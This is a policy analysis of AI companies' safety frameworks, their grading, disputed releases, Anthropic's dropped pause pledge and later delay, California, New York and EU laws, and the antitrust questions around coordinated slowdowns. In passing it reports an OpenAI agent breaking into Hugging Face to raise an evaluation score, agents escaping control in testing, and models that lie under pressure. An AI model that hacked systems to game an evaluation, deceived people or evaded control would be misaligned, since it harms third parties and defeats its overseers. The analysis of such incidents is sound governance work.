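The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and one might expect low scores in a young field. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing clause on every criterion. The answer is 54 percent, three times the median. No single company gets near that because the best clauses are spread across the industry:

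- Anthropic has a senior officer responsible for carrying out its framework (75 percent on that criterion).
- OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, give a board-level body power over risk decisions (90 percent).
- G42 promises yearly external audits of its compliance (90 percent).
- Meta describes how particular catastrophes could come about (41 percent, a low figure but the best available).

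Combining the best clauses from the companies' frameworks would give scores of 47 percent for identifying risks, 39 for analysing them, 54 for treating them and 75 for governance, an average of 54. The gap between the median score and the best available is widest in governance, where companies could borrow methods that banks and nuclear operators have used for decades. It is narrowest in risk analysis, where good methods may not exist yet.

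Most companies could promise much more by copying clauses from other companies' frameworks, though the clauses might not all work together, and the companies that wrote them might not follow them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. Such companies may find it easier to make strict promises because their models are less likely to trigger them.

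The most recent grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. A panel of seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Besides frameworks, the indicators cover areas such as testing, whistleblowing and harm that has already occurred. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The panel failed xAI, DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France.

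The table lists the companies that appear in at least two of these assessments. The second column gives the share of the White House indicators each company met, and the third gives its score from Stelling and colleagues. The last two columns give the panel's grades.

| Company | White House indicators met | Score for framework text | Panel's grade for framework | Panel's overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
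| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – | – |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | D | F |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – | – |

The percentages in the second and third columns aren't comparable. A company could meet a White House indicator by publishing evidence of one modest step, but Stelling and colleagues gave full marks only for a commitment of the highest standard.

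### How far to trust the grades

All three assessments depend mainly on what companies disclose, so they will underrate a company that works carefully but has a thin policy and overrate one that writes a good policy but doesn't follow it. The criteria also reward having a process, regardless of its quality. For example, a developer can score well for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that outsiders can't tell the cases apart without independent audits.

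Ratings also depend on the assessors' judgment. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's text was more explicit and DeepMind's left more to discretion. The Future of Life Institute's panel put DeepMind ahead of Meta. Its members chose their own weights within each area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far they disagreed. The two assessments are also not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for the section on frameworks, though the panel did its own grading.

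The graders also have stakes in the debate. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework, which it then ranked third. The Future of Life Institute organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement that calls for banning superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company loses marks for disagreeing with that policy. However, the panel includes Robert Trager, who co-wrote the paper arguing that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in AI safety.

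These interests are a reason to distrust small differences in grades, and perhaps the low grades overall. They matter less for specific findings that anyone can check, such as whether a framework names the person who can stop a release.

Access to a company's internal records would solve more of the problem than better scoring would. The evaluator METR recently reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that METR estimated the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders could not have learned this from a published policy. But Anthropic had invited METR, and the audits in the White House accord are also voluntary.

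### Releases that seemed to break the rules

Clear promises make it easier to notice a possible breach, but someone still has to decide whether one occurred. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model pursued aims its developers didn't intend. The article presents findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them.

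OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, but argued that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously over long periods, and it didn't believe this model could. But it said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

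OpenAI may be telling the truth about what it meant. Companies often find that a rule they wrote in advance fits a real case badly. But when Politico and its journalists disagreed about what their contract meant, an arbitrator decided. OpenAI wrote and interpreted its own rule, and no independent body was responsible for settling the question before it released the model.

xAI's framework contained a much clearer rule. In August 2025 the company set a limit based on MASK, a test of whether a model will state things it otherwise treats as false when a user puts it under pressure. If a model lied more than 50 percent of the time, xAI would not deploy it. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9 percent.

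xAI's reply was that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. This isn't absurd, since a programmer seldom asks a coding tool the kind of question that MASK contains. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do. A tool that falsely reports that its code passed every test could do a lot of damage. In any case, a company that wanted to exempt coding models could have said so in the framework, a week earlier. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49 percent, just inside the limit.

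In a third case, outsiders couldn't establish which model was involved. Under its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. On 12 February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think users had been running the new model all along, though Google's account may have been correct.

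### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The disputes at OpenAI and xAI were about what a rule meant. Anthropic instead changed its rule, dropping the commitment to pause from version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained the decision. Gallagher quotes him as writing that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic's testers found that a model had crossed a threshold, the company might have to accept a commercially devastating slowdown while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure, but said the pressure was real. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave TIME the simpler explanation that competitors were "blazing ahead".

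Pressure on the testers and competition are separate problems. The pressure is a reason to have someone else run the tests, since it would remain under a law that bound every developer but let each judge its own models. Competition is a reason to bind rivals too, as the free-riding model suggests. Dropping the pledge relieves the testers and removes the competitive handicap, but the public loses its assurance that the company would stop.

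Stelling and colleagues, who scored an earlier version of Anthropic's framework, contrast the company's long public explanation of its changes with changes at xAI and Google DeepMind that came with no clear justification. In its draft, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards, but in the final version it said only that it "may" give such experts fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by the example of a model that doubled the pace of AI progress. In its next version, it referred to "substantially accelerating" progress, without a number.

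By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining frameworks "across the board". The order of events only partly supports this, because the documents Stelling and colleagues scored, all from before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, already contained several provisions that took competitors into account. DeepMind could justify deployment by citing the small amount of risk it added relative to competitors. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Even Anthropic's older policy let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent ones.

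Clauses that judge a release by the risk it adds make sense for each company alone, but they restrain only the company that releases first. Suppose five developers each have a model that could help an attacker build a weapon. An attacker needs only one of them, so the first release creates nearly all the danger, and each of the other four developers can then correctly say that its own release adds very little. The least careful developer therefore sets the standard for everyone. A fixed threshold avoids this, but the Frontier Model Forum has pointed out that it puts a careful company at a disadvantage if others continue with weaker safeguards.

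Unlike the others, Anthropic's older clause required the company, if it lowered its safeguards for this reason, to publicly acknowledge the overall risk and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. The company therefore planned to seek a statute if voluntary restraint failed.

### A delay that nobody required

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model anyway, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026. He said that its purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved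 more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects. Ortutay adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

OpenAI had already paused its own model training in the summer of 2026 after an AI agent, trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

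*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a median estimate that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or roughly one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues in the meantime.

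Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland expects this to matter more. If the wait continued throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's latest forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would continue working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

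These estimates are very uncertain, and the AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, so it was unlikely to be impressed by a six-week delay. The estimates also don't measure the delay against the purpose Anthropic gave for it. If the company uses the time to stop a foreign state from stealing its next model, the delay will have been worth much more than two or three days. Outsiders may find that hard to judge, since companies rarely publish their security details.

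Amodei argues for acting alone on the grounds that good practices spread. In the same essay, he says he tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practices. Other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, which gives his argument some support, though the Seoul summit had a lot to do with that.

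There is also a little evidence that investors don't always punish restraint. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after the company went public. Share prices move for many reasons, though, and investors may have liked the delay partly because they expected it to cost so little.

The delay shows that a company can hold back without having promised to, and that competition doesn't always prevent it. But nobody outside Anthropic could have required the delay, and nobody outside it can decide whether January's safeguards are good enough. Adler made a similar point about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and not just ad hoc decisions. Many people who build these models seem to agree. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies wrote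 that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible.

### Developers with no framework

Even a perfect framework binds only the company that wrote it. Of the nine developers in the July 2026 index, four had no framework when evidence collection closed in June: DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral. The first three are the only Chinese companies assessed. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, but Z.ai (as Zhipu.ai) and Mistral did, and so had promised to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues name four more Seoul signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax and the Technology Innovation Institute.

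All four companies in the index without a framework release open-weight models, which anyone can download. This gap is more serious than the count suggests because many safeguards in a typical framework, such as filtering what users can obtain or cutting off someone who misuses the model, depend on the developer keeping control of it. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall the copies. Safety then depends almost entirely on the decision to release, and these companies have published no rule for making it.

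A company without its own safety framework may still follow government rules. The Future of Life Institute gave its panel a summary of China's binding laws, technical standards and policy guidance, and says that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect that regulatory environment. But it criticises Z.ai and Alibaba for leaving existential safety entirely to the government, which it calls "complete passivity". A supporter of statute might reply that, if a government's rules cover catastrophic risk, obeying them is at least as reassuring as obeying rules that the company can rewrite.

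Competition from these four developers, which have no frameworks, makes restraint harder for the developers that have them. Amodei estimates that American companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. With a lead that short, a capability that prompts one American company to add safeguards could be available within a year from a developer that has promised none.

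## Laws that make company safety frameworks binding

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. In Europe, developers can sign a Code of Practice under the AI Act. None of these laws sets a level of danger above which a developer must withhold a model.

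### What each law requires

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year are "large frontier developers" and have most of the law's duties. Smaller companies must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

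California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside assessors. The company chooses which tests to run. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were.

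The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of this wording but requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles the ten subjects. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, can write further rules and add reporting requirements.

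The AI Act's strictest duties apply to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European AI Office can extend them to smaller models. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | 10^25 operations, or designation |
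| What the developer discloses | Framework, plus a risk summary for each model | Same | Framework and model reports to the AI Office, with public summaries where safety requires them |
| Must it follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the Code |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

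The difference in thresholds could matter a lot. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a May 2026 count of three models above the American threshold and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. The true number above the American threshold is probably higher, because the count relies on outside estimates. None of the three models was Anthropic's, yet Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53.

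Both American laws were stricter in draft form. Late changes to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made assessments of internal use confidential, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. In July 2025, legislators had added a duty to hire outside evaluators, but they later removed it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

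New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). So developers did bargain over these laws, but with legislators rather than with affected parties.

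SB 53 is fairly close to Teubner's reflexive law, but nobody outside the company has to agree to the framework. The legislature could have given affected groups a role, as it did elsewhere in the bill. The 14-member body that would plan a public computing cluster includes three members from labour organisations and three from groups such as consumer advocates.

### How Europe wrote its Code

Many more people took part in drafting the European Code. Between September 2024 and July 2025, the AI Office collected comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text, with Yoshua Bengio chairing the group on technical measures to reduce risk. The developers also met the chairs in separate workshops.

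This is probably the closest frontier AI has come to the kind of procedure Teubner recommended. Still, most participants could only comment. A developer that disliked the final text could refuse to sign it, but civil society groups had no such leverage.

Outside testing was one of the main disputes. Companies argued that requiring it went beyond the AI Act, which accepts internal evaluation. Bengio replied that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". The final Code requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable evaluators. The second exception could apply often while few organisations can test frontier models. The Code still requires more than California or New York, where a developer only has to disclose whether it used outside evaluators.

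Most large Western developers signed the Code, including Anthropic and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Meta still has to obey the Act. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) that a developer outside the Code must show equivalent compliance by other means. Tesla, by contrast, had no obligations under the Swedish agreement it refused to sign.

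China requires providers of many public AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues find that these rules mostly target harmful content and security, and recommend that China also require frontier developers to have safety frameworks.

### One broken promise under three laws

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue promises in its framework that, before it releases any new model, an outside laboratory will check whether the model could help with biological weapons. In February 2027, a rival is about to launch a model and the laboratory needs another week, so the developer releases its own model before the check is finished.

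California's Attorney General could sue, because SB 53 penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The breach should be fairly easy to prove, since the developer has to publish the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Falsely stating that the laboratory had finished would be another violation. An employee responsible for managing such risks could report the breach with legal protection against retaliation, but only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the law doesn't specify whether an untested release counts as one violation or several. The penalty section provides only for monetary penalties, so the model would stay on the market.

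New York's Attorney General could bring much the same case, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Act does not give private citizens a right to sue. The new office could pass on what it knew, but it can itself fine developers only for failing to file a registration statement or correct a false one, at $1,000 a day.

**European Union.** A developer that had signed the Code would have broken it unless one of its two exceptions applied, and a laboratory's need for another week doesn't obviously fit either. The AI Office could demand documents and test the model. If it found a breach of the Act, the Commission could fine the developer up to $600 million and require it to restrict or withdraw the model. Companies that build products on the model would have a right to complain. A developer that hadn't signed would have a better defence, because the Act doesn't require outside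 testing, but the developer would have to show that its own tests were good enough.

The American penalties are very small for a company that takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If the new model added 1 percent to revenue, waiting a week would cost $3.8 million. Breaking the promise would therefore be profitable even if both states were certain to sue and each won $1 million. The bad publicity might cost the developer more than the fines.

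A well-advised developer would avoid breaking the promise by changing "will" to "may" before the release, then publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days, as both states require. The change doesn't need either state's approval. The developer might even argue that it could release the model before publishing the change, though a court could well decide that the old text applies until the new one appears. Changing the framework wouldn't free a signatory in Europe from outside testing, because the Code also requires it.

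### Enforcement and federal opposition

The Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026).

The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in November 2026. The title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July. It also alleges that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it days later, and that the company has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

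The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 punishes. The state may have preferred the older laws because they let it ask a court to order changes as well as impose penalties. SB 53's reporting rules also fit the attack badly, because a break-in that injured nobody might not count as a reportable incident. A loss of control is reportable if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, the harm must be catastrophic in scale, or the model must have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

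California has also struggled to get information. The state served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Under SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no power to inspect a developer's records or test its models.

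European enforcement is newer still. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026.

The Trump administration has been trying to override the state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. An executive order that December set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. Gallagher points out that the White House's proposals contained no federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards.

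In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered a stronger approach, reviewing the most capable models before release, but the order it issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme.

Zhang and colleagues note that an executive order generally can't override these state laws without an act of Congress. SB 53 was still in operation in November 2026, when Ziosi and colleagues published *Trust but Verify* (2026), which gives advice on implementing it. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, American developers' frameworks would become unilateral commitments again, except where European law applied.

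### Anthropic's two frameworks

When a law penalizes companies for breaking their promises, they have a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to outside testing can face a penalty for missing one test, but not if it said only that it "may consider" testing. Under SB 53, firm commitments carry more legal risk than vague ones, even though auditors rate them higher.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, calls the framework significantly thinner than the policy. It defines tiers of risk but, in Gallagher's reading, doesn't attach binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic complied with the framework, because the company made it easy to comply with. Gallagher expects other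 developers to do the same if even the most safety-conscious one treats the law as a reason to minimise its commitments.

Anthropic said at the time that the compliance framework was for SB 53 and other regulation. Its voluntary policy would continue to set out what the company thought best practice should be, even where that differed from what the law required.

Keeping two documents may have saved some useful promises. A voluntary policy can include experiments and ambitions that a company isn't sure it can achieve, and lawyers might remove many of them if each could lead to a lawsuit. But keeping two documents also means that the public can't enforce the more demanding one, which is the one Anthropic's reputation for safety mostly rests on.

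The separation between Anthropic's voluntary policy and its legal framework probably made little difference when the company dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Even if the voluntary policy had been the legal framework, SB 53 would have allowed the change, provided that Anthropic published the new text and a justification. The separation does protect the company if it breaks a promise in the voluntary policy before changing it.

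That protection may not be complete, because SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. The Attorney General could try to use this rule if Anthropic claimed in its voluntary policy to be running a test that it wasn't. A promise about the future would be harder to challenge, and the law exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

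### Who should decide what a framework contains

Ziosi and colleagues make the case for leaving the content to companies. Legislators who act early may entrench bad rules, they argue, while those who wait leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by trusting developers, who have much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, which officials can then check and use to write better laws. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has argued separately that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, and one of the report's writers has joined Anthropic.)

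The drafting of RAISE shows how quickly a specific rule can become outdated. An earlier version singled out distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of stronger models. This was probably a response to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had just released a cheap and capable distilled model. CSIS points out that an equally dangerous small model made by another technique might have escaped the rule. Legislators removed the reference to distillation.

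But this argument depends on someone checking that developers follow their frameworks, and California has done much less about that than about disclosure. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that the state needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Checking also achieves little if the framework is weak, because even an inspector with full access to a developer's records could only confirm that the developer had followed it.

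This is the main reason to put some minimum content in the law. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but argues that the regulated companies shouldn't write them either. In American accounting, an independent board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed that, for AI, the government instead define the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Either kind of body could update its methods faster than a legislature could. But accountants had decades of practice to draw on, while nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from frontier models.

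Some minimum requirements don't depend on that knowledge. A law can require independent testing of a model before release without specifying the tests, or require notice before a developer weakens its framework without dictating what the framework contains. Such rules would go out of date slowly, and they would have stopped the developer in the example from changing its promise the day before release.

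Illinois kept a requirement that developers use outside evaluators in Senate Bill 315, which it had recently approved when CSIS finished its analysis in June 2026. That requirement would apply whatever a developer's own framework said, although the results would still depend on the quality of the evaluators and the access they got.

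## What law would have to supply before affected parties could bargain with developers

The laws on safety frameworks make developers write rules and follow them, but they don't give anyone outside the company the means to negotiate over those rules. Labour law has given workers such means in most rich countries. It exempts unions from competition law, determines who represents the staff, lets people enforce agreements they didn't sign and requires employers to negotiate. In some countries it also extends agreements to firms that took no part in them. People affected by AI have very little of this legal support, unless they bargain as employees.

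### Immunity from competition law

Competition law forbids rivals from fixing prices or jointly holding back supply. A union does something close to both, because its members agree not to sell their labour below a certain rate. Without an exemption, a collective agreement on pay could be an illegal cartel.

The EU's exemption comes from *Albany*, a 1999 judgment of the European Court of Justice. Albany, a Dutch textile firm, objected to paying into an industry pension fund that unions and employers had set up and the government had made compulsory. The Court accepted that collective agreements restrict competition, but reasoned that applying competition rules to them would seriously undermine their social aims. An agreement is exempt if it results from bargaining between employers and workers and aims to improve pay or working conditions.

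American law reaches a similar result by statute and case law. The Clayton Act of 1914 declares that human labour is not a commodity, and later legislation protects strikes. Courts added an antitrust exemption for the agreements themselves, mainly those on pay, hours and working conditions.

Both exemptions are for workers, which created a problem for Hilfr, the Danish cleaning platform. Under its first agreement with the union 3F, in 2018, cleaners normally became employees after 100 hours of work. The rest remained freelancers, and the platform also set a minimum price for their work. The Danish competition authority objected that freelancers are businesses, so a common minimum price could restrict competition between them. In 2020 Hilfr promised to drop that minimum and to make clear that the other cleaners were its employees. Its 2024 agreement avoids the problem by making every cleaner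 an employee.

Many creators are freelancers. In 2022 the European Commission said it would not enforce competition law against collective agreements by self-employed people who work alone and either are in a similar position to employees or face a much stronger customer. This helps some illustrators and translators, but it binds only the Commission and doesn't cover publishers with staff. American freelancers have less protection. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that private lawyers in Washington had taken part in an illegal boycott when they refused to take on more poor defendants until the city raised their fees, even though better pay might have improved their clients' defence.

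Residents and ordinary subscribers face less antitrust risk when they bargain together because they aren't competing businesses. An agreement between a residents' group and one developer also doesn't restrain rivals. The risk arises when several developers sign together, which they would need to do to stop each other from free-riding.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 18 September 2026 four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They are seeking an injunction and damages of three times their losses.

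The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the complaint dates most of the coordination to 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, and Altman then said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as proof that they went ahead anyway.

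Companies can support a slowdown in public without agreeing to one, and they may generally lobby for regulation together. But OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, so the plaintiffs have more evidence than a set of similar statements.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the people suing to stop an agreement between developers accept each company's right to slow down alone and object only to collective restraint. The plaintiffs don't say the safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. The plaintiffs are themselves affected parties, and a supporter of statute could make their lawyer's argument.

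Good motives may not protect developers from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court refused to weigh safety against competition.

### A waiver, guidance or neither

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in July by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would create an exemption that lets companies share information about serious AI security risks and agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of models. These risks include help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Before agreeing to a delay, the companies would have to notify the Justice Department of the risk and the planned restriction, but they wouldn't need its approval. If sued, the companies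 would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security purposes.

*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports the bill because legal uncertainty may deter legitimate cooperation. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in that year's defence bill.

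Opponents suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Specialists are less hostile to cooperation, but most of the antitrust experts who responded in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and many preferred guidance from the agencies. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

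Guidance could be a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. A letter would be quicker than legislation and easier to withdraw. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But a letter binds only the department, so it wouldn't have stopped the four subscribers from suing.

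A state could offer stronger protection. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that states can authorise developers to cooperate on safety despite federal antitrust law. Under a doctrine that the Supreme Court began to develop in 1943, private conduct is immune from that law if a state has clearly chosen to displace competition and actively supervises the result. The supervision would help here because an official would have to review what the developers had agreed.

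The Senate bill has no comparable check, and it would do little for affected parties. They would have no part in agreeing to a delay, and the Justice Department would have to keep the companies' notices secret. The bill also requires an agreement to be almost exclusively for security, which could exclude a broader bargain, such as a delay combined with payments to creators. An exemption designed for bargaining with the public would probably protect an agreement between developers only if an independent representative had signed it.

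### Who may speak for users or the public

A union gets its mandate from its members, who can vote out its leaders or leave. In the United States, it can also win a workplace election and then represent everyone in the bargaining unit, including those who voted against it. In return, it must represent all of them fairly. Both methods need a list of the people concerned. Employers have one for their workers, but there is none for the general public.

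Users are an intermediate case. A developer knows who its subscribers are, so a law could require it to let them elect representatives. Turnout might be very low, though, and subscribers may want faster and less restricted models, so their representative could reasonably bargain for less safety than non-subscribers would like.

The subscribers' lawsuit uses another method, the class action. Four people have asked to represent all the companies' paying customers, and a judge must first decide whether their interests and lawyers are suitable. Members of a class seeking damages can usually opt out. A class action allows a few people to negotiate a settlement for millions without an election, but it works best when everyone has the same kind of claim, and people who might die in a future pandemic have no claim yet.

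EU law also lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of consumers. To bring cases in other member states, an organisation must be non-profit, have at least a year's record of public work, disclose its funding and be independent of businesses. Similar rules could stop a developer from funding the organisation it bargains with, though independence from companies wouldn't give that organisation a mandate from the public.

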